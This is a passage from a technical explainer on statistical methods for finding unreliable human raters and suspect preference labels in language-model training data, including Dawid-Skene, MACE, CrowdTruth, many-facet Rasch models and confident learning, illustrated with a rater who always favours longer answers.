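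The second step recalculates each pair. Where A and B chose the shorter answer, the weight for "longer" is 0.8 × 0.167 × 0.167 × 1 = 0.022, and the weight for "shorter" is 0.2 × 0.833 × 0.833 × 1 = 0.139. The probability that the longer answer is right falls to 0.022 / (0.022 + 0.139) = 0.14. R4's vote has no effect because it multiplies both weights by 1. The next round raises A's and B's estimated accuracy to 86% and 88%, and the calculation repeats until the estimates stop changing. A real project needs more than two informative raters, because two people's votes give only three independent proportions, too few to estimate five unknowns.

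The model can favor a category that most raters did not choose. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, two weak raters choose category 1 and a stronger one chooses category 2, which is also the more common category. The model gives category 1 a probability of only 0.11. This is partly because category 2 is more common, but even if both were equally common, category 1 would have a probability of 0.34 and category 2 would still be more likely.

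The developer's choice of label names also affects whether a table can show why a rater does poorly. In the example, R4's two rows are identical, which shows that R4's choices don't depend on the true label. If the developer had recorded "left" and "right" instead, as most rating software does, R4's table over many pairs would show 75% correct on each side. A careful but less skilled rater would have the same table, so the developer could see that R4 did worse than the compliant raters at 90%, but couldn't tell which kind of rater R4 was.

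Simulations suggest that the fuller model is worth using when some raters are bad. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of them adversarial. With three labels per item, majority vote was right 81.2% of the time and Dawid-Skene 88.2%, a gap of 7.0 percentage points. When mediocre raters replaced the two adversaries, the gap shrank to 3.3 points (85.4% against 88.7%). The gap was widest, at 8.7 to 10.8 points, when raters' errors depended on the true category, as R4's do.

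*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied the model to preference labels. Its main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, who could prefer either answer or declare a tie. The researchers scored each rater by averaging their estimated accuracy over the three possible true labels. The mean score was 0.646, most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8, and a few fell below 0.4. Most of the lowest scores belonged to people who had labelled very little, so the estimates were unstable. A developer who flagged everyone below 0.4 would mainly have flagged people with few labels. The published files for a second dataset, HelpSteer2, do not identify the raters, so the researchers used each label's position in the file as a substitute. Those scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, but they cannot be matched to individual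 raters.

Language models trained on the reweighted labels generally did better on two public benchmarks. One model's win rate on a benchmark of difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. This supports using the method to clean training data, but Huang and colleagues did not check whether the low-scoring raters had broken any instruction.

### MACE and CrowdTruth

MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, replaces the table with a simpler account of what raters do. On each item, rater j gives the true label with probability θ, the rater's competence. Otherwise, the rater is "spamming" and picks from a personal distribution of habitual answers, regardless of the item. The chance of a correct label is therefore

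θ + (1 − θ) × (how often the habit happens to produce that label)

A compliant rater who is right 90% of the time and has no favourite side has a competence of 0.8, because 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. R4's competence again depends on how the choices are labelled. If the labels are "left" and "right", it is 0.5, as if R4 tried on half the pairs and flipped a coin on the rest. If they are "longer" and "shorter", it is 0, and R4's habit is to choose "longer" every time.

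Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three language tasks for which experts had supplied correct answers, and measured how well raters' scores correlated with their actual accuracy. The correlations were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13 for average kappa, and 0.91, 0.90 and 0.90 for the best version of MACE. Kappa's correlation was low on the third task because nearly everyone gave the same few correct labels, which makes agreement by chance look high. MACE improved the final labels much less than it improved the ranking of raters. Compared with majority vote, label accuracy rose from 90% to 93% on the first task and from 93% to 94% on the second, and did not rise on the third.

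CrowdTruth assumes that disagreement on an unclear item is weak evidence about the rater. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) scores each rater by multiplying their average agreement with each other rater by their similarity to the combined votes of all the others. Both measures give more weight to items on which raters agree, and the first also gives more weight to agreement with higher-scoring raters. Because item scores and rater scores depend on each other, the calculation starts with every score at 1 and repeats until the scores stabilise.

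On a question with two options, an item's starting weight is the share of rater pairs who agree. If six raters split three to three, 6 of the 15 pairs agree and the weight is 0.40. This low weight helps protect raters from blame for a badly written item. But the same method also reduces the weight of the items that expose R4. When five compliant raters choose the shorter answer and R4 chooses the longer one, R4's dissent lowers the item's weight to 0.67. Later rounds partly correct this as R4's score falls.

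### What happens when developers remove the lowest scorers

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested these scores on data in which the original researchers had marked some raters as spammers. They considered 22 datasets but could use only two, mostly because the others had no record of the spammers or had lost their labels.

In the DICES-350 dataset, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale. Its creators had marked 19 of the raters (15%) as spammers. In a survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online marketplace for small tasks, 207 workers answered 16 questions about their experiences of such work on a seven-point scale, and 40 of them (19%) were marked as spammers. In both datasets, everyone answered every item.

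The researchers ranked the raters by MACE competence, by CrowdTruth score, by average kappa and, as a baseline, at random. They then removed more and more raters from the bottom of each ranking. At each step they recorded how many raters the method had classified correctly, how varied the remaining labels were, and how far each item's average label had moved from the average among the unmarked raters.

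On DICES, removing people by kappa or MACE classified raters better than removing nobody, but only while the researchers removed less than 10% of the pool. The best results came from removing 2 to 4%, or about three to five people, which left at least 14 of the 19 marked raters in place. CrowdTruth quickly did worse than removing nobody. On the MTurk survey, no method beat removing nobody at any point. Removing nobody is hard to beat because it already classifies 85% of DICES raters and 81% of MTurk workers correctly. A method does better only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers.

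With every method, removing more than about 5% of people moved the average labels away from those of the unmarked raters. On the survey, removing fewer changed the averages little. On DICES, CrowdTruth distorted the averages after far fewer removals than the other methods did. It also reduced the variety of the labels most, which suggests that it was removing people with unusual opinions.

The researchers then examined the marked raters' answers and found most of them indistinguishable from everyone else's. The few raters who stood out gave nearly the same answer throughout, whereas all three methods work best on people who answer at random. To confirm this, Fleisig and colleagues replaced the real spammers with simulated ones. All three methods found many of the simulated spammers in both datasets when the spammers clicked at random. Kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets when the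 spammers always gave the dataset's most common answer. MACE found all of these spammers on DICES but failed on the survey. Most survey questions had the same most common answer, so a person who always gave it matched MACE's estimate of the truth and looked competent.

The spammer marks are uncertain because the original researchers based them partly on labelling behaviour, along with attention checks and details such as timing. If they looked for repeated answers, the raters they marked would include people who repeated themselves. The simulations do not have this problem, so they are better evidence that the methods overlook fixed answers.

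### Filtering when the rubric has a correct answer

Both datasets were collected to preserve differences of opinion. Some of the effects that Fleisig and colleagues measured as harm aren't harmful when the rubric settles the question. A rater who sincerely believes that longer answers are better adds variety to the labels, but the developer asked about factual errors. The rubric decides which label is correct, so the average of all well-meaning raters isn't the right target. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) makes the same distinction for Dawid-Skene, describing it as suitable when disagreement comes from rater error but not when the developer wants to record the disagreement.

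So there is no reason to apply the 5% limit to a prescriptive question. If one of six raters ignores the rubric, the developer should act on that rater, even though one rater is 17% of the pool. The limit is still a sensible precaution for a question in the same project that asks for the rater's own view, such as which answer is more helpful overall.

The difficulty of detecting raters who always give the same answer does carry over to R4, whose only answer, "longer", is correct in 75% of pairs. R4 looks unusual only because compliant peers choose the shorter answer in the other pairs. If the longer answer were nearly always right, R4 would be as hard to find as the simulated spammers in the survey. Many of the marked raters also looked ordinary, so a normal agreement score doesn't clear a rater. A low score is grounds for flagging a rater and checking their labels, but not for removing them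 automatically. Neither dataset can show how often such flags would be right under a detailed rubric.

### When most raters share the same habit

All of these methods use the other raters as the standard, so they assume that most raters follow the rubric, or at least that those who break it do so in different ways. To show what happens when this is false, the table gives the average kappas in a pool of six raters as more of them adopt R4's habit.

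| Raters who always pick the longer answer | Their average kappa | Compliant raters' average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 6 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 2 of 6 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 3 of 6 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 4 of 6 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

If four of six raters always pick the longer answer, the two compliant raters become the outliers, and a developer who removed the raters with the lowest agreement would remove the only people applying the rubric. Raters who pick the longer answer never disagree with one another, while compliant raters make independent mistakes. As a result, two raters with the habit are enough to hide it, and three, still not a majority, are enough to reverse the ranking.

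Dawid-Skene and MACE don't solve this. If the labels are recorded as "left" and "right", the best fit to the votes of the pool with four such raters treats the longer answer as always correct. The four would appear to make no errors, and the compliant raters would appear to be right only 70% of the time. The estimated labels would be wrong in a quarter of all pairs, and the model would assign them a probability of 1. Renaming the labels "longer" and "shorter" would expose the four, but a developer would do this only if they already suspected that some raters were choosing by length.

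Treating votes that come from a shared habit as independent evidence produces false certainty. Suppose the odds that the longer of two answers is right start at 3 to 1, and four raters choose it while two choose the shorter. If all six were independent and 90% accurate, each vote would change the odds by a factor of nine, and the result would be 3 × 9⁴ / 9² = 243 to 1 for the longer answer. But the four chose the longer answer out of habit and would have done so whether or not it was right, so their votes carry no information. Counting only the two raters who followed the rubric, the odds are 3 / 9² = 1/27, or 27 to 1 for the shorter answer.

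Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove a general version of this. Under a persistent shared bias, a method that assumes independent judgements can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. Their main example is also a preference for the longer answer. Adding more raters who share the bias makes the problem worse, so a developer may have to get a fresh label or send the case to an arbitrator instead. Knowing each rater's accuracy isn't enough to avoid the error. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case with three language models as judges, two of which tend to make the same mistakes. A method that assumes independence chooses the wrong label in this case, even when it uses the correct error rates for each judge.

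Raters can make the same errors without sharing a rule like R4's. Passonneau and Carpenter recall a project on marking names in text, in which several annotators missed the same hard-to-spot names and so agreed on the wrong answer. Raters at the same contractor may also have learned the same misreading of a clause in training. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a partial remedy for labels produced by language models. The method sorts the sources of labels into at least three groups, allows any amount of shared error within a group, and assumes independence only between groups. A developer could apply it to human raters by grouping them by contractor or training session. This would fail if all the groups shared the same habit, as they might with a preference for long answers.

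The developer can also find groups of like-minded raters by looking at the individual kappas instead of the averages. In the pool with four R4-like raters, those four have a kappa of 1.00 with each other and 0.40 with the compliant pair, who have 0.64 between themselves. Dumitrache and colleagues regard finding such groups as one of the uses of their agreement score. But the developer can't tell from the kappas which group is following the rubric, since a group of flawless raters would also agree perfectly.

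That information has to come from outside the comparison. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that a Dawid-Skene model fits the data equally well if the true and false labels are swapped and the error tables are adjusted to match. The developer must therefore specify at least one rater who is better than chance. Gold items provide a firmer standard, because all four R4-like raters would fail every item on which the shorter answer is correct. The developer can also include the known answers in the comparison. MACE accepts known labels for some items and uses them to estimate the rest. Hovy and colleagues found that it produced more accurate labels than majority vote did with the same number of known answers, especially when there were only a few.

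## How do rating models separate strict raters from raters using another criterion?

Many projects ask raters to score answers one at a time, say from 1 to 5, instead of choosing between two. A rater who follows the rubric but scores everything a point lower than colleagues will often disagree with them, and so will a rater who scores by length. Adding a constant corrects the strict rater's scores, because they still put the answers in the right order, but it can't correct scores based on length. Educational testing has the same problem with essay markers and usually handles it with the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's strictness first so that developers can examine the differences that strictness doesn't explain.

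### The many-facet Rasch model

An essay's mark depends on more than the essay. The Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009) lists the writer's proficiency, the difficulty of the task, the marker's severity and the marking scale itself. It calls each of these a facet and traces the many-facet model to work by Linacre in 1989. For a person rating a language model's answers, the model is

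log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k

where P_k is the probability that the rater gives score k and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next lower score. The terms on the right are:

- θ, the quality of the answer.
- δ, the difficulty of the question in the rubric. Raters may give high scores for clarity more readily than for factual accuracy. The testing literature calls each such question an item.
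- ρ, the severity of the rater. A higher value means lower scores for the same answers.
- τ_k, the threshold for score k, which captures how hard it is to get from one score to the next. Moving from 4 to 5 may take more than moving from 3 to 4.

All four terms use the same unit, the logit. One extra logit of quality multiplies the odds of the higher score by about 2.7.

Suppose the thresholds for scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −2.1, −0.7, 0.7 and 2.1, and the difficulty is 0. An answer with several factual errors has a quality of −1.3. A rater of average severity (ρ = 0) gives it a 1 with probability 22%, a 2 with 48%, a 3 with 26%, a 4 with 4% and a 5 with 0.1%, so its expected score is 2.1. A slightly better answer, with a quality of −0.3, has an expected score of 2.8 from the same rater. From a strict rater with a severity of 1, this better answer also has an expected score of 2.1, because −0.3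 − 1 = −1.3.

Describing each rater with one number takes fewer parameters than a Dawid-Skene table, which ignores the order of the scores and so needs 20 error rates per rater on a five-point scale.

### Why raters need answers in common

Suppose one team of raters averages 3.2 and another, working on different answers, averages 2.5. The second team may be stricter, or its answers may be worse. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell which, because the equation contains only the difference between answer quality and rater severity. Lowering both by one logit for all of the second team's raters and answers leaves every prediction unchanged.

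A model can better tell strict raters from weak answers when raters score some of the same answers. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) suggests three to five raters per answer, but warns that this isn't enough if one group scores answers that nobody else sees. Either at least one rater has to work with both groups, or both groups have to score some of the same answers. Assigning answers to groups at random also helps, because the average quality of each group's answers should then be similar.

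A few shared answers give only a rough comparison of severity. If one rater from each team scores the same 10 answers, the 95% range for the difference in their severities is at best about ±1.1 logits. That is wider than the gap between the average and the strict rater above. With 100 shared answers, the range narrows to about ±0.35.

### Residuals, infit and outfit

Once the developer has fitted the model, every rating has an expected value and a variance. The residual is the observed score minus the expected score, and the standardised residual divides this by the standard deviation:

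z = (observed − expected) / √variance

For the answer with several errors, the expected score is 2.1 and the variance is about 0.6. If a rater of average severity gives it a 5, the standardised residual is z = (5 − 2.1) / √0.6, or about 3.7. If the strict rater gives a 2 to the answer with a quality of −0.3, the score is 0.8 below the expected score for an average rater, but only 0.1 below the expected score for this rater. The standardised residual is less than 0.2 in size, so the model treats the low score as normal for that rater.

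Two statistics summarise a rater's residuals:

outfit = average of z² over the rater's ratings

infit = (sum of squared residuals) / (sum of variances)

Infit and outfit are both close to 1 when a rater's scores scatter as much as the model predicts, but they are weighted differently. According to Winsteps' *Fit diagnosis*, a help page for Rasch software, outfit is more sensitive to unexpected scores on answers that are very good or very bad for that rater, and infit is more sensitive to unexpected patterns of scores on answers near the middle.

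For example, a rater might give 20 ratings, of which 19 scatter as expected with a variance of 0.6 each. The last is a 3 for an almost perfect answer, where the expected score is 4.9 and the variance is 0.1. Its squared residual is 1.9² = 3.61, and its z² is about 36. Outfit rises to (19 + 36) / 20 = 2.75, but infit rises only to (11.4 + 3.61) / 11.5 = 1.3. Because one slip on an answer that is easy to rate can produce an alarming outfit, the developer should look at the individual ratings before judging the rater.

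Winsteps' *Diagnosing Misfit* classifies fit values between 0.5 and 1.5 as productive for measurement, values from 1.5 to 2 as unproductive but harmless, and values above 2 as damaging. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used the 0.5 to 1.5 band in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* to check whether poorly fitting raters explained their results on news summaries. They caution that a large residual may come from disagreement between raters, a badly fitting model or some structure that the model leaves out.

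### A strict rater and R4 on the same answers

In the pairwise task, R4 always picked the longer answer. Suppose R4 then scores single answers for factual accuracy, under a rubric that still excludes length as a criterion. R4 gives every long answer a 5 and scores short answers as a compliant rater would.

The sample has 100 answers whose quality many other raters have already established. Accurate answers have a quality of 1.3 and inaccurate ones −1.3. Accurate answers make up 15 of the 20 long answers and 40 of the 80 short ones.

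The model first looks for a severity that explains R4's total score. R4's generosity to long answers raises that total, so the fitted severity is about −0.5, which makes R4 look like a mildly lenient rater. This estimate also makes the expected scores for short answers slightly too high. The residuals then split as follows:

| R4's ratings | Number | Average residual | Average standardised residual |
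|---|---|---|---|
| Long, inaccurate answers | 5 | +2.5 | +3.1 |
| Long, accurate answers | 15 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Short, inaccurate answers | 40 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Short, accurate answers | 40 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

R4's largest residuals are on the long answers that deserved low scores. Long, accurate answers deserve high scores anyway, so R4's 5s there leave only small residuals. The small negative residuals on short answers arise only because the fitting procedure makes each rater's residuals add up to zero. A developer who saw only the short-answer residuals might wrongly conclude that R4 marks short answers harshly.

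The next table compares R4 with other kinds of rater on the same 100 answers. The last column is severity on long answers minus severity on short ones.

| Rater | Severity | Infit | Outfit | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant, average severity | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Compliant but strict | +1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| R4 | −0.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | Strongly negative |
| Picks scores at random | +0.1 | 4.4 | 4.5 | +0.7 |
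| Gives every answer a 3 | +0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | +0.7 |

Severity alone would flag the strict rater, whose ordering of the answers is sound, before R4. Infit and outfit would flag R4 first, but they depend heavily on the share of long answers in the sample. If R4 scores 180 short answers and the same 20 long ones, both statistics fall to about 1.35, well inside the acceptable range, even though R4 is still scoring the same way.

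The rater who gives every answer a 3 shows an extreme form of central tendency, a habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) lists central tendency as one of five rater effects, along with severity, randomness, halo (letting one impression colour the scores on every question) and severity that varies with what the rater is scoring. Infit is one of three model-based indices of central tendency in use since the early 1990s (Jin and Eckes, 2022), but this rater's infit of 1.2 is ordinary and doesn't reveal the habit. Jin and Eckes prefer to estimate central tendency directly, alongside severity.

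One way to measure central tendency is to give each rater their own thresholds. If the thresholds are far apart, the middle scores cover a wide range of quality. In the example, an answer with a quality of 2 has a 41% probability of getting a 5. If a rater's thresholds are twice as far apart, the probability drops to 7%. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish therefore use the standard deviation of a rater's thresholds as an index, with larger values indicating central tendency. Elsewhere in the paper, they associate avoiding extreme scores with thresholds that are close together, which contradicts both the index and the model.

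### Testing directly for an effect of length

Infit and outfit pool all of a rater's residuals, so they can't show what the surprising ratings have in common. To test a suspected cause, the developer adds a term for it:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − ρ − τ_k − β

Here β is the extra severity that one rater applies to answers with a certain feature, such as being long. The rater is equally strict with long and short answers if β is zero, and more lenient with long ones if it is negative. Testing researchers call such a difference in severity differential rater functioning.

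R4's severity on the short answers is 0. A rater with that severity would be expected to give the 20 long answers a total of about 69 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5, or 3.9 after allowing for uncertainty in the severity. R4 gave them 100 points, about eight standard deviations more. Adding another 100 short answers would not weaken this result, because the long answers are tested separately. Since R4 gave every long answer the top score, no finite value of β fits best, and the software will report a very large negative value or mark the estimate as extreme.

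The developer must name the feature in advance or search through many. Checking 300 raters on five features takes 1,500 tests, and a 5% threshold would produce about 75 false flags even if every rater followed the rubric. Requiring a difference of 3.5 standard deviations would reduce the expected number of false flags to fewer than one.

Raters who ignore length can also have a nonzero β, as the last two rows of the table show. Raters who guess or always give a 3 appear to be 0.7 logits stricter with long answers. The long answers in this example are better on average, so any rater who doesn't reward quality will seem to penalise them. For R4, the test shows only that scores rise with length beyond what accuracy explains. Showing that R4 judges by length itself would require further evidence.

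The same term works for pairwise preferences. A rater's severity isn't a problem there because it lowers both answers' scores equally and cancels out. The log-odds of choosing A over B are the difference in quality, plus the rater's bonus for length if A is longer, or minus that bonus if B is. This is the Bradley-Terry model with one extra number per rater, and that number would be very large for R4.

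### Fifteen raters of news summaries

Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to human ratings that OpenAI had collected to compare summarisation systems. Fifteen trained raters scored summaries of news articles on coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality, each from 1 to 7. The 6,312 ratings cover summaries from 19 sources, including several language models, human writers and a baseline that copied each article's first three sentences.

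At least two raters scored each of 371 summaries. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones, ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for factual accuracy. These figures look poor partly because most raters gave 7s so often that chance agreement was high. On factual accuracy, raters gave the same score 68.5% of the time.

The model identified Raters 2, 6 and 8 as consistently lenient and Raters 4, 10 and 12 as mostly severe. Rater 10 also had widely spaced thresholds for many of the systems, a sign of central tendency. This rater stood out so clearly that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommended a closer look without applying a formal rule.

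A rater can stand out from the others while still following the rubric. The instructions for factual accuracy capped the score at 5 if a summary contained anything, however small, that was absent from the article or contradicted it. A rater who enforced this cap while colleagues overlooked small errors would look severe and would rarely use the top of the scale. Rater 10 may have misused the scale or may have been the most careful reader of the instructions. The severity and threshold estimates are compatible with both explanations, and only checking the scores against the articles could show which is correct.

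Adjusting for differences between raters also changed the ranking of the systems. On raw averages, the best language model was T5, which had been trained to imitate summaries, and the best model trained on human feedback came third. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above every other system and the human writers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked strong only because lenient raters scored them.

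This explanation is doubtful, because most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on. A strict rater would then have lowered every system's average by a similar amount, leaving the order largely unchanged. The new ranking may owe more to how the researchers fitted the model. They could not estimate a single model covering all the systems, so they fitted it separately for each one, and separate fits do not automatically share a zero point. Even a simpler model with no rater terms moved one of the human-feedback models up a place. Many summaries had only one rater, and there were only four questions. The researchers call the work a proof of concept, and it is better evidence that rankings can depend on the scoring model than that the new ranking is correct.

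### Problems that high agreement can hide

Raters can agree closely while using a scale in a way that makes its steps meaningless. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) found this in a study of hate speech, which compared nine language models with a scale based on ratings from 11,143 people. Those people had answered ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. Because the raters being tested were models, the results illustrate the diagnostics but don't show how often people have these problems.

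On a working scale, each threshold is higher than the one before. If the threshold for a 3 is lower than the threshold for a 2, then 2 is never the most likely score at any level of quality. The language models' thresholds for the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide were in no consistent order. Yet their agreement on violence, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected statistic, was 0.758, which would have passed an agreement check.

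Disordered thresholds can also point to a fault in the rubric. The human dataset's creators had already found that people didn't use the five options on the genocide question as intended, and merged them into two. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that analysts in the Rasch tradition treat poor fit as information about the raters, the questions or the concept, rather than adding parameters until the model fits.

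All nine language models were less severe overall than the median person, meaning they labelled comments as hateful more readily. But their severity varied by question. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a term to the rating model for each combination of rater and question, 30 of the 90 terms were statistically significant. The language models were especially quick to apply the overall label "hate speech" and generally slow to say that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Based on the largest disagreements, the researchers suggest that the language models read these severe questions more literally than people did. For human raters, such a term could locate a misread clause, because a rater who misread it would be unusually strict or lenient on one question and ordinary on the rest.

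The researchers also tested whether each rater's severity changed with the group a comment was about. The change was significant for 82 of 126 combinations of rater and group. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the human scale predicted. Reversing the order of the questions also changed severity, significantly for four models. The odds of moving up to the next, more hateful option fell by a factor of 1.31 for MiniMax M2.5 and 1.84 for GPT-OSS 120B. An agreement score for the same ratings would combine these effects into one figure.

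### Ratings that change over time

The standard model gives each rater a single severity for the whole project, but raters may become stricter as they gain experience or more lenient as they tire. To check for this, the developer can divide a rater's work into periods and add a term for each period, like the term for length.

Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, go further in two ways. First, they let a rater's severity depend on the quality of the previous answer. Suppose a rater's severity rises by 0.3 logits for each unit of quality. After an excellent answer with a quality of 2, it rises by 0.6 logits, which would lower the score of an average answer in the R4 example by about 0.4 points. The same average answer would score higher after a poor one.

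Second, they let the raters' ability to tell good answers from bad ones change over the session. Their model multiplies the right-hand side of the Rasch equation by a factor called discrimination. If an answer is 2 logits above the threshold between two adjacent scores, a rater with a discrimination of 1 has an 88% chance of choosing the higher score over the lower. If fatigue halves the rater's discrimination, the chance falls to 73%. The standard model assumes that all raters have equal discrimination, which Mignemi and colleagues consider unrealistic.

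They applied the model to a smell test with a known presentation order and to assessments of health professionals, but not to ratings of language models. The change in discrimination is an average over all raters, so it can show that raters in a pool tend to tire, but not that a particular rater has tired. A developer also needs to store the order in which each rater saw the answers.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under sustained stress, for instance from reading about violence and abuse, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation over answers that move on to practical help. Unlike a fixed habit such as R4's, this would be a change within one person over time. It might also affect many raters at once, because people at the same contractor often share schedules, pay and material.

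Such shared conditions would make a large pool of raters less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, the standard correction for clustering divides the number of raters by 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, leaving the equivalent of about 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is an illustration, since nobody has measured this correlation among people who rate language models. Testing the reward model on held-out labels wouldn't reveal the problem, because the same stressed raters would have produced those labels.

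The proposal is a hypothesis with an audit plan, and no data yet confirm it. Its evidence that annotation work is stressful comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, not from preference rating. The most direct of its five predictions is that raters favour validating answers more as they see more distressing content. Testing this requires labels linked to individual raters over time, and companies keep these labels private.

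The public part of the plan examines models instead of raters. It would give 200 prompts to three versions of one open model, saved at different stages of training. The prompts would be divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety cases. The researchers would measure features such as how early each reply validates the user's feelings. They say this pilot would test only whether their measures work. Even if the replies differed as predicted, the cause could be the training data or the designers' intentions.

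A company with timestamps and rater identities could run a more direct test by adding terms for recent exposure to distressing prompts to the rating model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that their hypothesis would lose support if labels stayed stable over time once the analysis accounted for topic, model version and rubric changes.

### Few ratings and shared habits

Estimates for raters who have given few ratings are unreliable. In the R4 example, the 95% range for a rater's severity is about ±0.8 logits after 10 ratings and ±0.18 after 200. Infit and outfit also vary by chance. After 10 ratings, roughly one in ten raters who follow the rubric would have an outfit above 1.5.

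Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the lowest and highest 2.5% of raters on each measure. This rule always flags about 5% of a large pool, however well the raters perform. It can help a developer decide whom to review first, but not estimate how many raters have a problem.

Mild departures are hard to detect even with the right statistic. *Detecting rater bias using a person-fit statistic* simulated checklist-based assessments and used a different measure of how unusual a rater's scores are. It reports detection rates of up to 90% for strict raters with more than half of their checklist altered, but only around 15% for lenient raters with a tenth altered. A rater who judges by length only when two answers seem equally accurate would be closer to the second case.

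If all the raters share a departure from the rubric, more data won't reveal it. *Analysis of rater severity on written expression exam using the MFRM* defines severity as a tendency to give lower scores than expected in light of other raters' scores for the same people, so raters who are all equally strict don't count as severe. Similarly, if every rater adds the same bonus for length, the model can raise the estimated quality of each long answer by that amount and predict every rating just as well. The residuals stay small, infit and outfit stay near 1, and the length terms stay at zero because each measures only a difference from the other raters.

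If most raters share the habit, the ones who follow the rubric become the outliers, as they do in comparisons of agreement, and they have the large residuals.

The remedy is again a standard from outside the pool, in this case a set of answers whose quality is fixed in advance. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the quality of comments at the values from human ratings and estimated only how the language models used the scale. In a project with a written rubric, an adjudicator can set the scores of a few dozen answers, including long ones with errors and short ones without. Once those scores are fixed, a bonus for length can no longer be counted as quality, and the length term becomes negative for every rater who gives that bonus.

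## How are individual suspect labels found?

The methods so far test raters, so they need many labels that can be traced to the same person. Public preference datasets often have only one label per pair of answers and, like HelpSteer2, no record of who gave it. Without that record, a developer can't calculate a rater's kappa, severity or score on gold items, but can still check whether each label fits the content of the two answers and the other labels in the dataset. This check is useful even when the raters are known, because good raters also make mistakes.

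Asking raters to confirm their choices would find few of these slips. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped participants' recorded preferences between texts, and the participants missed 91% of the swaps.

### Families of error detection

Klie, Webber and Gurevych (2022), in *Annotation Error Detection*, compared 18 methods for finding wrong labels on nine English datasets. The labels applied to whole texts, single words or phrases, for example marking a name as a person or a place. None of the datasets contained preferences between two answers, but the same families of method can be adapted to them:

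| Family | A label is suspect if | Example with preference labels |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Nearly identical items usually have another label | Two almost identical pairs have opposite choices |
| Model-based | A model trained on other labels finds it improbable | A reward model scores the rejected answer much higher |
| Training dynamics | A model is slow to fit it during training | The reward model contradicts the choice through most of its training |
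| Proximity | The item is unlike others with that label, or its neighbours have mixed labels | Similar pairs have no consistent choice |
| Ensemble | Several models or methods reject it | Five of six reward models prefer the rejected answer |
| Rules | It breaks a condition that someone wrote by hand | The rater chose an empty answer |

Klie and colleagues found that, among methods that classify each label as right or wrong, one of the simplest did best overall. It flags every label that differs from a model's prediction. Its F1 score was 0.81 on travel enquiries with randomly inserted errors, but only 0.32 on CoNLL-2003, a collection of news reports with errors made by human annotators. Human errors are harder to find because, unlike the inserted errors, they vary with the true label. The study did not test hand-written rules, because each dataset needs its own.

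Researchers often test reward models on random errors too. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes flipping a fixed share of choices at random as a standard protocol. A method that passes this test may still miss R4, whose errors all favour longer answers.

Detectors also flag some items for which two labels are valid, so a flagged label may not depart from the rubric. Klie and colleagues consider these flags useful because the developer can then clarify the guidelines.

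### Confident learning step by step

Confident learning, one of the 18 methods, allows for a model that is surer of some labels than of others. *Confident Learning* (2019) introduced it, and *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used it to select labels for human review. It works as follows:

1. Make held-out predictions. The developer divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine and predicts the labels in the tenth. Repeating this for each part gives every item a prediction from a model that never saw its label.
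2. Set a threshold for each label. The threshold t_j is the average probability that the model gives to label j, taken over all the items recorded as j.
3. Find the conflicts. An item recorded as i is a conflict if the model gives some other label j a probability of at least t_j. The number of conflicts of each kind also gives an estimate of how often raters record i when the true label is j.
4. Rank the conflicts, starting with the recorded labels that the model finds least probable, and review them from the top.

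The first step matters because a model can memorise a wrong label and then reproduce it. When Klie and colleagues used the same data for training and prediction, the share of errors that confident learning found dropped by 63 percentage points on one collection of film reviews and by 82 on another.

Suppose, as in the earlier reward-model example, that R4 supplies a tenth of the labels and the model reproduces the pooled choices exactly. The model then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.91 when that answer is longer and 0.81 when it is shorter. If the labels are "left" and "right", the threshold for each is 0.80. When R4 picks a longer answer on the left but the shorter one on the right is correct, the model gives "right" a probability of 0.81, which is just above the threshold, so R4's label is a conflict. If that probability were 0.60, the label would not be a conflict, even though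 the model would still disagree with R4.
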